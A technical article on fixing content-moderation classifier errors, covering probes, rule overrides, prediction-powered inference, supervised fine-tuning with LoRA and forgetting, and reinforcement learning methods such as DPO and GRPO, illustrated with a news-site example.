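| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0 → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8 → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3 → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1 → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8 → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5 → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six settings, but over-blocking rose in three of them. An increase of 7 points, as with Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, would mean wrongly flagging about 6,900 more of the news site's 98,000 acceptable comments to catch at most 400 more violations. Probes trained on the site's own traffic would probably reverse fewer "safe" verdicts, because violations are much rarer there.

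The layer can also enforce a rule that the classifier never learned. The test policy prohibited an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver were not trained on this rule, but on PKU-SafeRLHF the probes raised the classifiers' recall on it to within 1.8 points of their recall on familiar rules.

A language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the labels by applying the written policy. It agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% in WildGuardMix. When the researchers scored the corrected verdicts against the human labels, agreement rose in four settings and fell in two. The largest fall was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard's original score was probably inflated, since its training data included many of the test items. Even so, the fall shows the risk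 of using labels from a model less accurate than the classifier, because the probes learn that model's mistakes.

An operator also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which commercial services don't usually provide. When the probes had only the classifier's score, they caught 22% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 missed on PKU-SafeRLHF, down from 70% with the internal state. For WildGuard on WildGuardMix, the share fell from 29% to 3%. Many of the missed items had confident "safe" scores, which explains why the internal state could help where a new threshold couldn't.

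The method needs many labels at first but far fewer for later updates. The researchers used 80% of each dataset to train and calibrate the probes, roughly 13,000 items for PKU-SafeRLHF and 9,400 for WildGuardMix.

### Repairing the layer when the content changes

Sandoval and Topcu also tested whether new labels could repair the layer after a change in traffic. They used Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix and left ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, out of the probes' training. In each of 100 simulated episodes, ten per category, they gradually added one of these categories to the traffic. An alarm sounded when the probes' estimates suggested that errors had become more common.

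After each alarm, the system retrained the probes with 300 new labels and tested them on another 300. It accepted the update if, compared with before the change, recall had fallen by no more than 5 points and over-blocking had risen by no more than 5 points. If the update failed, the system added 300 training labels and tried again, up to a total of 1,200 training labels. An episode could use at most 1,500 labels, including the 300 for testing.

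The system repaired 79 of the 100 episodes by this standard, 64 of them on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels per episode across all 100. When it could use all the available data, it repaired 87. The other 13 never passed, even after 1,800 to 3,700 labels.

These figures probably overstate how much the new labels helped. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The old probes may already have been good enough in many episodes. Their median recall in the repaired episodes was 79% before the update, and the only published standard, which covered one episode, set a minimum of 76%. The tests were also imprecise, with a typical error of 3 to 7 points in recall.

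Adding one new category after another was harder. In each of five such sequences, the system made between zero and four successful repairs before it failed. Three sequences ended when a repair failed, and two ended when a new category did not trigger an alarm, so nobody labelled examples of it.

The researchers planned to fine-tune the classifier for episodes that the probes couldn't repair. They tried this once, on a disinformation episode that had used up all 3,720 available labels. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 with LoRA on 480 of those labels, using five random seeds. Recall rose on average from 76.3% to 82.5%, but over-blocking rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. Four of the five fine-tuned versions exceeded the over-blocking limit on a test set of 2,820 items. The researchers then refitted the probes on 300 labels. With the probes added, all five versions met the standard, with a recall of 79.2%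 and over-blocking of 3.3%.

Fine-tuning may not have been necessary, though. On the same larger test, the original classifier with refitted probes also met the standard, with a recall of 78.4% and the same over-blocking. It had failed earlier on a test with only 47 unsafe items, so each one counted for about 2 percentage points of recall. The news site should repeat a failed test on a larger sample before paying for fine-tuning.

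### Rules that override the model

A simpler layer is a set of written rules that override the model's answer. If spammers paste the same scam link into hundreds of comments, the news site can block the link directly. Such a rule requires no access to the model's internals, and an editor can see exactly why a comment was blocked.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write such rules as text patterns, based on labelled examples, and to revise them when they fail. The system keeps a revision only if it doesn't lower the F1 score on separate data or if it improves precision. The finished rules run without the language model.

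When two rules conflict, the system applies the one with higher priority and breaks ties by precision. It adjusts precision for the number of matches, so that a rule can't win just because of a few lucky matches. For example, at a 95% confidence level, a rule that was right in both of its matches gets an adjusted precision of 34%, while a rule that was right in 95 of 100 matches gets 89%.

People can correct these rules in plain language. In a test on court decisions, a rule for finding quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". One sentence of feedback helped raise the F1 score for quantities from 5.7% to 35.6%. The repair round covered three rules and took 92 seconds. The score for another type of information, which the feedback didn't mention, fell by 2.7 points, but scores varied by about 3 points between repeated runs.

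The model still has to classify the many inputs that no rule covers. On banking requests, 126 rules covered 62.5% of the test items with 97.6% precision. In the court decisions, rules did better than a language model on types with a regular form, such as dates, and worse on types defined by meaning, such as organisations. The news site could therefore use a rule for the scam link but not for quoted insults, because matching a text pattern doesn't show whether the writer agrees with the quotation.

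### Correcting a total without correcting the decisions

Sometimes an operator needs an accurate total more than accurate individual decisions. Pinterest's classifier, for example, estimates how often users see forbidden content. A random audit can correct such an estimate without changing the classifier:

corrected total = classifier's total + N × average of (reviewers' label − classifier's label)

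Here N is the number of items in all traffic, a violation counts as 1, and an acceptable item counts as 0. The average is over the audited items.

The news site's classifier flags 2,580 of 100,000 comments, although only 2,000 break the rules. In a random audit of 5,000 comments, reviewers would find about 20 misses and 49 wrongful flags. The average difference between the reviewers' labels and the classifier's would be (20 − 49) / 5,000, or −0.0058. Over 100,000 comments that is −580, so the corrected estimate of violations would be 2,580 − 580, or 2,000. The estimate's typical error would be about 16% smaller than if the site had used the audit alone. The correction would not change the label on any comment, so the 980 wrongly flagged comments would stay flagged and readers would still see the 400 violations the classifier missed.

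Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, combine it with fine-tuning by using some labels to train the model and the rest to correct the average of its predictions. They estimated the average rating in a set of wine reviews with about half as many human labels as they would have needed to reach the same accuracy by averaging human ratings alone.

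Ye and colleagues also found that a model with consistent errors can give a more precise estimate of an average than a model whose errors are smaller but vary more. If a model rates every wine exactly two points too high, for example, the correction removes the whole error from the average. They therefore trained the model to make its errors consistent, which reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22 to 42% compared with ordinary training. That objective wouldn't suit the news site's moderation, because a classifier that consistently scores comments too high will wrongly flag some of them even if the site can correct the total.

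## Correcting the model by supervised fine-tuning

Some errors remain after every change to the prompt and the parts around the model. If the news site's classifier still gives similar scores to quoted insults and real ones, the site can train the model itself to tell them apart.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs the whole prompt, including the policy and the comment, with a label, which is the answer the model should have given. An example can also include a written reason before the label.

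### How one example changes the model

For each example, the training algorithm computes a loss called cross-entropy from p_y, the probability that the model gave to the correct label y:

loss = −log p_y

The loss is 0 if the model was certain of the correct label, and it grows as p_y falls towards 0. The algorithm then works out how the loss depends on each label's logit z_k, the score behind label k's probability:

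∂loss / ∂z_k = p_k − 1[k = y]

The term 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others. The algorithm adjusts the weights to move each logit in the direction that reduces the loss. The correct label's logit gets an upward push of 1 − p_y, and every other label's logit gets a downward push equal to its probability.

| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Push on the correct label |
|---|---|---|
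| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects the model's most confident mistakes most strongly, which is useful because a new threshold can't fix them. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this by treating SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p_y for the correct label, where p_y is the probability the model gives that label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.02 would produce it only about once in 50 attempts, but the reward of 50 makes up for that, so SFT can still teach the label.

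Fine-tuning also pushes the model strongly towards wrong labels, because an example's push is one minus the probability the model gives its label. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 on each of 1,000 comments, and reviewers have mislabelled 10 of them. Each mislabelled comment pushes with a strength of 0.98, or 9.8 in total, while the other 990 push with a total of 19.8. The 1% of labels that are wrong therefore produce about a third of the push. Before training, the site should run its current classifier on the training examples and ask new reviewers to relabel those with the highest loss, without seeing the original labels.

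If an example includes a reason, the algorithm adds up the loss over every token. With a 60-token reason and a one-token label, the label supplies only one of 61 terms, so training may mostly teach the model to imitate the reason's wording. A site that doesn't need explanations can train on the label alone.

### Building the training set

The site's complaints produced 334 corrected examples, of which 294 are false positives. If the site trained on the false positives alone, every label would be "acceptable". A model could then reach a loss of 0 by accepting every comment, without learning anything about insults or quotations.

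Adding the 40 missed violations doesn't solve the problem. Imagine that training could change only one number, a constant added to the "violation" logit of every comment. The gradient for that constant, summed over the examples, is:

sum of (p_violation − 1[violation]) = predicted number of violations − actual number of violations

Suppose the classifier gave the 294 false positives an average violation probability of 0.8 and the 40 misses an average of 0.2. It then predicted about 243 violations (294 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2), but the set contains only 40. Training lowers the constant, which makes the classifier less likely to flag anything. This is over-correction, in which the model fixes the reported errors but makes new ones elsewhere.

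To prevent it, the site should add decisions that the classifier got right. A model that stopped flagging everything would then have a high loss on the real violations. The site already has many such examples from failed appeals and its audits:

| Source | Acceptable | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | 294 | 0 |
| Failed appeals | 0 | 160 |
| Confirmed reports of missed violations | 0 | 40 |
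| Audit of 500 flagged comments | 190 | 310 |
| Audit of 1,000 passed comments | 970 | 30 |
| Total | 1,454 | 540 |

A comment may appear in two rows, and the site has to set some of these examples aside for validation and testing.

The mixture is still biased towards leniency, because 49% of the 954 flagged comments in the table are violations, compared with 62% of all the comments the classifier flags. The site can correct this by multiplying the loss on each acceptable flagged comment by 0.6.

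Violations also make up 27% of the whole set but only 2% of real traffic. To match the traffic, the site would need about 26,000 acceptable comments for its 540 violations, and most would be easy ones that barely push the model. Training on the richer mixture is more efficient, but the model's scores will be too high. If the examples with each label were typical of that label, the site could correct the odds, p / (1 − p), with a formula:

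corrected odds = model's odds × (true odds / training odds)

The true odds of a violation are 0.02 / 0.98 and the training odds are 540 / 1,454, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of about 5%. Complaints aren't typical comments, so the site should treat that figure as a rough guide and recalibrate the scores with its weighted audit.

The training set also needs similar examples with different labels, such as the 38 acceptable and 62 abusive comments that contain the same insult. The model then has to use the rest of the comment to tell them apart. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026), which describes a compliance classifier for financial conversations, included 20 such hard negatives in a set of 219 labelled transcripts.

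The training prompt should match the one the site uses in production. *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to classify galaxies did worse when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. A site that edits its policy after training should therefore repeat its tests, even if the edit is small.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to each original weight matrix W:

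new matrix = W + (α / r) × B × A

The rank r determines the size of the small matrices B and A, and α scales their effect. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B and A together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. The operator can store B and A, together called an adapter, separately from the model.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models and four customer tasks, which were broader than classification. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss. Full fine-tuning had a slightly lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA did as well or better on the tasks themselves. Increasing LoRA's rank helped up to about 64, and rank 32 was nearly as good.

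*QR-LoRA* (2025) found a larger difference on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. With 2,000 training examples, full fine-tuning was about four percentage points more accurate than LoRA. But that test used a rank of only 2, and O'Neill and colleagues found that even rank 8 was too small for their tasks. LoRA with a rank of 32 or 64 is a sensible first choice for the news site.

The operator also sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. For LoRA, O'Neill and colleagues got the best results at about 0.001 on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was about 0.00003. They chose these rates for performance on the trained task, and a lower rate may preserve more of the model's other abilities.

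### When to stop, and resetting the threshold

As training continues, the model starts to memorise its examples. The compliance classifier's training loss fell from 0.322 to 0.017, but its validation loss was lowest at step 60 and then rose. The validation set had only 21 transcripts, so the best stopping point was uncertain.

O'Neill and colleagues saw the same pattern with 5,000 examples. Validation loss reached its minimum within about two passes through the data, then rose in every test, while task scores held steady or improved.

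Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same because the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 comments wrong. If it gives the correct label for each of those comments a probability of 0.2, each mistake has a loss of 1.6. If further training lowers that probability to 0.01, each has a loss of 4.6. Accuracy is still 90%, but a confidence threshold is now less useful for separating doubtful decisions from clear ones.

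Fine-tuning can improve calibration. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, fine-tuned two small models to sort one person's email and measured the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy. For choosing a message's type, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 29 to 8 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 26 to 13 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's gap was 11 points with 200 training labels, so adding nearly 400 more did not improve its calibration.

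Either way, the old threshold no longer means the same thing after training, so the site should recalculate it from held-out, weighted audit data. Otherwise the site could mistake a general shift in the scores for a better or worse model.

### How many labels SFT needs

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) found that 16 examples were too few for LoRA to learn the test task, but 64 or more helped substantially. Lucca tested with more examples and recorded the predictions before training. The models learned to answer five questions about each email, such as its type and whether it needed a reply. Lucca compared them with a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that used word and letter-sequence frequencies. The table shows the percentage of 135 test emails whose type each method identified correctly.

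| Training labels | Logistic regression | 0.8-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| 50 | 68.1 | 49.3 | – |
| 100 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 70.4 | – |
| 300 | 73.3 | 77.8 | – |
| 400 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| 587 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred labels. Fine-tuning raised both models more than 20 points above their untrained scores, but it didn't clearly beat logistic regression. The 95% interval for logistic regression's final score is about 15 points wide, which is larger than any difference between methods from 100 labels on. On the three yes-or-no questions that controlled the email assistant's actions, logistic regression had higher average accuracy at every number of labels. It also ran in under a millisecond, while the larger model took 1.7 seconds.

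The total number of labels matters less than the number for each category. Lucca's training data had only seven offers and eight spam emails. The logistic regression never predicted either category, and the fine-tuned models recognised spam in only some runs. Lucca recommends at least 15 training examples of every category before another attempt. By that standard, the news site's 540 violations could include too few examples of some rules if most are violations of the same rule.

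More labels bring diminishing returns. Ye and colleagues found that a smooth curve could predict how much each extra label would help, and that prompting worked better than fine-tuning when labels were very scarce. O'Neill and colleagues tripled their training data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, which cut validation loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on another. In all 12 comparisons, including longer runs, the loss was also lower when they used new examples instead of repeating old ones, for instance making one pass through 10,000 examples instead of two passes through 5,000.

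Good labels can make up for a small training set. Google found that 250 to 450 expert labels worked better than 100,000 from crowd workers. Large sets of cheaper labels can still help. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) trained a model at Meta to detect misleading ads, using about 120,000 examples labelled by a larger model and a small set labelled by humans. Ordinary SFT raised F1 from 64% to 75% on legitimate ads and from 92% to 93% on misleading ones. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't establish how many cheaper labels would match one expert label.

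Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, found that language models were already effective at choosing among fixed options without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly helped smaller models and complex routing tasks. These results suggest checking whether the model needs fine-tuning before training it.

### Forgetting

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one of four customer tasks, the models' scores on the other three fell by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model correctly followed 73% of general instructions after two passes through the training data, but 34% after eight.

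The news site needs its classifier to apply its other rules and to follow the policy when an editor changes it, but not to write code. If every training example uses the same policy text, the model can learn to ignore that text. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided this problem by varying their policies.

SFT may cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. For similar improvements on the new task, scores on unrelated tests barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell much further with SFT.

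They found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs:

KL = sum over answers of p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

The KL divergence between the old and new models is 0 if both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives less probability to answers that were likely under the old one. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and with language models it explained 71%.

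The digit experiment also suggests why the methods differ. The model had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. SFT trained the model to copy one particular choice of correct answers, even if it was already more likely to give others. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer, so the model could keep giving the ones it was already likely to give. When SFT used the correct answers closest to the model's existing tendencies, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

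*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of classification. In the model, each label has several equally correct wordings, such as "4" and "four". SFT learns the teacher's favourite wording as well as the label, and this can temporarily disrupt decisions the classifier used to get right. In simulations where the teacher had no favourite wording, the gap between the two methods disappeared with very large samples, but SFT still made more errors with small ones.

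A classifier that answers with a fixed 0 or 1 has only one way to word each correct answer, so this cause of forgetting should matter less. Consistent with this, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give one-token labels on 42,000 examples of possible cyber harm, and the model's scores on tests of instruction-following and general knowledge didn't measurably change. The risk is higher when the model also learns to write reasons. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on written solutions from a different model family forgot more broadly than one trained on solutions from its own family. If the news site trains on reasons, it could use its own classifier to generate several for each example and keep those that are sound and lead to the correct label, but the classifier may never produce such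 a reason for its most confident mistakes.

### A reply to "RL's Razor"

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from poor training settings. They compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use software tools. The version trained with a lower learning rate and fewer examples per update scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities.

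The usual way of choosing settings hides this option because it considers only the new task. On chemistry questions, the settings with the best chemistry score gained 2.2 points over a more balanced choice but lost another 7.1 points on older abilities. Joshi and colleagues instead chose the settings with the highest sum of two changes:

change in accuracy on the new task + change in average accuracy on older tasks

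With this rule, SFT did about as well on chemistry and tool use as self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers. But on bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

The reply weakens the case against SFT but doesn't settle the dispute, because Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, and Joshi and colleagues mainly compared SFT with self-distillation rather than with reinforcement learning. In their one direct comparison with reinforcement learning, well-tuned SFT matched it on the new task and lost almost no performance on other tasks. Learning from the model's own answers seems to make forgetting less sensitive to the settings, but careful SFT can often avoid forgetting too.

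The news site can apply the same rule by choosing the version that does best on both the corrected errors and its other policy rules. It has to test the model on those policy rules directly, because neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes predicted severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. The tests needn't be large, since testing three of their nine groups of older abilities identified the same settings as testing all nine.

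Two changes to the training can also reduce forgetting. The site can mix in examples of other tasks, as *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024) did by using equal amounts of task data and general data. It can also add a penalty for moving too far from the old model, as Li and Wagle did to protect their models' ability to write ordinary text:

total loss = −log p_y + β × KL

A larger β preserves more of the old behaviour. The site should calculate the penalty on inputs whose answers it wants to keep, since a penalty on the corrected errors would pull the model back towards its old answers.

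### Synthetic variants of scarce corrections

The site has only 40 reported misses, and some rules may have none. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a language model could generate the missing examples of violations. Their system summarises an ad and the page it links to, then a second model compares the summaries with the policy. To create training data, another model rewrites the summaries, for example so that the page no longer offers what the ad promised. It writes "hard positives", which are violations that look acceptable, and "hard negatives", which are acceptable cases that look like violations. Each real ad yields four to six new examples.

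One version of the system trained on no real misleading ads, only on legitimate ones and invented variants. On the real test ads, it came close to the version that trained on both kinds of real ad:

| Version | F1 on misleading ads | F1 on legitimate ads |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 92.2% | 64.9% |
| Real and synthetic violations | 93.7% | 79.3% |
| Synthetic violations only | 93.6% | 78.2% |

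The untrained system was only 1.5 points behind on misleading ads, so the close match there is weaker evidence than the 13-point gain on legitimate ads. That gain didn't come from synthetic data alone, because both trained versions also used reinforcement learning to improve the summaries over three rounds. In the first round, before reinforcement learning, adding synthetic examples to the real ones raised F1 on legitimate ads by only half a point.

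The test also covered only one policy, and the published scores imply that about three quarters of the weighted test ads were misleading. At the news site, where 2% of comments break the rules, a small rise in false positives would lower precision much more.

The site could still use the method to get more training examples from its 40 misses. For each miss, a language model could write several abusive variants and several acceptable comments that share its vocabulary. Reviewers should check the labels, because a variant meant to be abusive may be harmless. The site should make variants only from comments in the training set, so that near-copies don't appear in the test set. The test set also needs real violations, because a classifier that catches invented abuse may still miss the abuse that readers write.

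### Access, upkeep and new base models

SFT requires either access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. The computing can be cheap for a small model. Lucca trained on free online hardware, and the compliance classifier runs on a single graphics processor that costs $134 a day. A fine-tuned model can memorise its training text, which is why Lucca didn't release the adapters. The news site should protect its own adapters as carefully as the comments it used to train them.

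An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. When the site replaces that model, it has to train a new adapter, so it should keep the labelled examples, the prompt and the training settings. Some settings may carry over. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for one model family also worked well for another. Validation loss is not a reliable way to compare models from different families, because the model with the lower loss can still do worse on the task. The site should compare the old and new models by their decisions on the same comments. It should also test the new model before training it, since a better base model may already get some of the old corrections right.

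## Correcting the model by reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning requires the operator to supply the exact text the model should have written. The news site can do this for labels but not for reasoning, because its reviewers record only a clause and a few words from the comment. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever the model writes, so it can train a classifier to reason before it answers even if nobody has written examples of good reasoning.

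### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They worked in four steps:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each new request, and people ranked them.
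3. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred.
4. The main model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers, with this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the difference in scores into a probability. In step 4, training doesn't maximise the reward alone. Jiang and colleagues write the usual objective as:

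average reward − β × KL

This is the same kind of KL penalty that can limit forgetting in SFT. It matters here because the reward model was trained on a limited set of answers, and it may give high scores to bad answers if the main model starts writing text very different from those.

A reward model is useful when no program can check an answer, such as whether an email sounds polite. A classifier seldom needs one, because once reviewers have settled that a comment is acceptable, a program can give a reward of 1 for the answer "acceptable" and 0 for anything else. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) contrasts RLHF with this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on known answers, software tests or formal checkers. OpenAI's documentation for reinforcement fine-tuning describes a grader that compares the model's output with a reference text. A reward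 model trained on the news site's labels would only add its own mistakes.

### When preferences still help

Comparisons are more useful when the classifier also writes a reason for its label. Two reasons can lead to the same correct label even though one cites the right clause and the other contains a made-up quotation. A reviewer can pick the better reason without writing an ideal one. An operator can also use a rubric, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges the output against each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward, so the reward depends heavily on how well that model judges.

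Comparisons can also help when labels are graded or disputed. Reviewers who can't agree whether a threat is a 3 or a 4 on a severity scale may still agree that it is worse than another threat. If six of ten experts call a comment a violation, ten separate comparisons preserve the disagreement that a single label would lose.

Some operators have only thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on such data by making approved answers more probable than they were in the starting model and disapproved ones less probable. If the classifier has only two labels, the operator can use SFT instead, since a thumbs-down on one label implies that the other is correct.

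With twenty labels, disapproval gives little information about which label is correct. Suppose a classifier sends a support request to "billing" with a probability of 0.70, and gives "refunds" 0.20 and "technical" 0.05. Lowering the probability of "billing" raises every other label's logit in proportion to that label's current probability. The logit for "refunds" therefore rises four times as much as the logit for "technical", so the classifier tends to move towards its second choice even if "technical" is correct.

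### Direct preference optimisation with two labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, as *CLSGen* (2026) explains. For a classifier, the preferred answer is the right label and the rejected one is the wrong label. The margin m is the log of the right label's probability minus the log of the wrong label's, and m_ref is the same margin in the starting model. The loss is:

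loss = −log σ(β × (m − m_ref))

Suppose the news site's classifier flagged an acceptable comment with m_ref = −4, giving the right label a probability of only 1.8%. Training raises the margin to −1. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 and the size of its gradient with respect to the margin falls from 0.50 to 0.05, so training on this comment has almost stopped. But the right label still has a probability of only 27%, and the classifier will flag the comment until the margin rises above zero. DPO's loss doesn't account for this threshold because it depends on how much the margin has improved from m_ref.

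With a smaller β of 0.1, the same improvement lowers the loss only to 0.55 and the push hardly weakens, so further training may carry the margin past zero. The site would have to check the model's decisions, because a falling loss doesn't mean they are right.

SFT doesn't have this problem. With two labels, its cross-entropy loss is −log σ(m), which is DPO's loss with β = 1 and m_ref = 0. At a margin of −1, the gradient of SFT's loss with respect to m still has a magnitude of 0.73. DPO also starts with the same size of gradient with respect to m on every pair, whether the classifier was badly wrong or already right, because m equals m_ref at the start.

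DPO makes more sense for the written reasons. Misra and colleagues apply it to user edits and also test a version that adds the SFT loss. For labels, the SFT loss would keep pushing the model until its answer was right. *Xuanwu* (2026) compared DPO on a spam classification task with two methods that learn from sampled answers and a reward, and one of these, GRPO, gave the clearest gains.

### What a 0/1 reward teaches

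If the model receives 1 for the correct label y and 0 for any other, its expected reward is p_y, the probability it gives that label. The derivative with respect to each label's logit z_k is:

∂p_y / ∂z_k = p_y × (1[k = y] − p_k)

The part in brackets is the push from SFT. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by p_y, because the model earns the reward only when it happens to give the correct answer. For a confident error with p_y = 0.02, the push on the correct label is 50 times weaker than with SFT.

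Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, reduces this gap by rescaling the rewards. (The "policy" in its name is the model being trained.) *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how much weight each method gives to easy and difficult items. Applied to a classifier, the weights imply these average pushes on the correct label's logit:

| Probability of the correct label | SFT | Plain reinforcement learning | GRPO |
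|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

GRPO updates the model seven times as strongly as plain reinforcement learning does when the model makes a confident error. But it updates the model just as strongly when the decision is already right, whereas SFT concentrates its updates on the errors.

The same researchers tested the difference on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training an image classifier either with cross-entropy or with a reward of 1 for the correct class. Cross-entropy training improved steadily. Plain reinforcement learning made little progress even with many samples per image, because the untrained classifier was rarely right. The researchers' own method, which averages over only the successful samples, came close to cross-entropy when it had enough samples.

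An operator who needs only a label therefore has little reason to use reinforcement learning, since the model's probability for the correct label is directly available and SFT can raise it. But if the model reasons first, that probability depends on all the lines of reasoning it might write. There are far too many to add up, so reinforcement learning has to sample some and reward those that end in the correct label.

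The weaker push on confident errors at least limits the damage from wrong labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the 10 wrong labels produced about a third of the push in SFT. With plain reinforcement learning or GRPO, they would produce about 1%, because the model would almost never give the answer that the wrong label rewards.

This protection disappears on comments where the model is uncertain, because a wrong label there changes the model as much as a right one. That may help explain why researchers disagree about noisy labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to incorrect rewards, while Ahmed and colleagues expected the errors in their machine-generated labels to affect reinforcement learning in particular.

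A 0/1 reward also encourages extreme scores. Suppose 70% of a group of similar comments break the rules and the model can't tell which. If it answers "violation" with probability s, its expected reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1. Cross-entropy loss is lowest at s = 0.7, the true share. This reward alone doesn't train a classifier to express uncertainty in its scores, so the operator will find it harder to set a useful threshold.

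### How GRPO uses groups of answers

GRPO trains on one input at a time as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same input, for example 16, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer a reward R.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the size of each update, and often a KL penalty, keep the model from changing too fast.

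If one of 16 answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26. If eight are correct, the correct answers get +1 and the incorrect ones get −1. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the label reward contributes nothing to the model's update.

This makes confident errors hard to correct. When p_y = 0.02, the chance that all 16 answers are wrong is 0.98^16, or 72%, so the model would usually learn nothing from the 16 lines of reasoning the site paid for.

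In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had already fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and they then had it give eight answers for each training example. All eight were right for 69.5% of the examples and all eight were wrong for 8.6%, so only the 21.9% with both right and wrong answers could contribute to training. Among the examples that a larger model had failed to solve in four attempts, all eight answers were wrong for about 54%.

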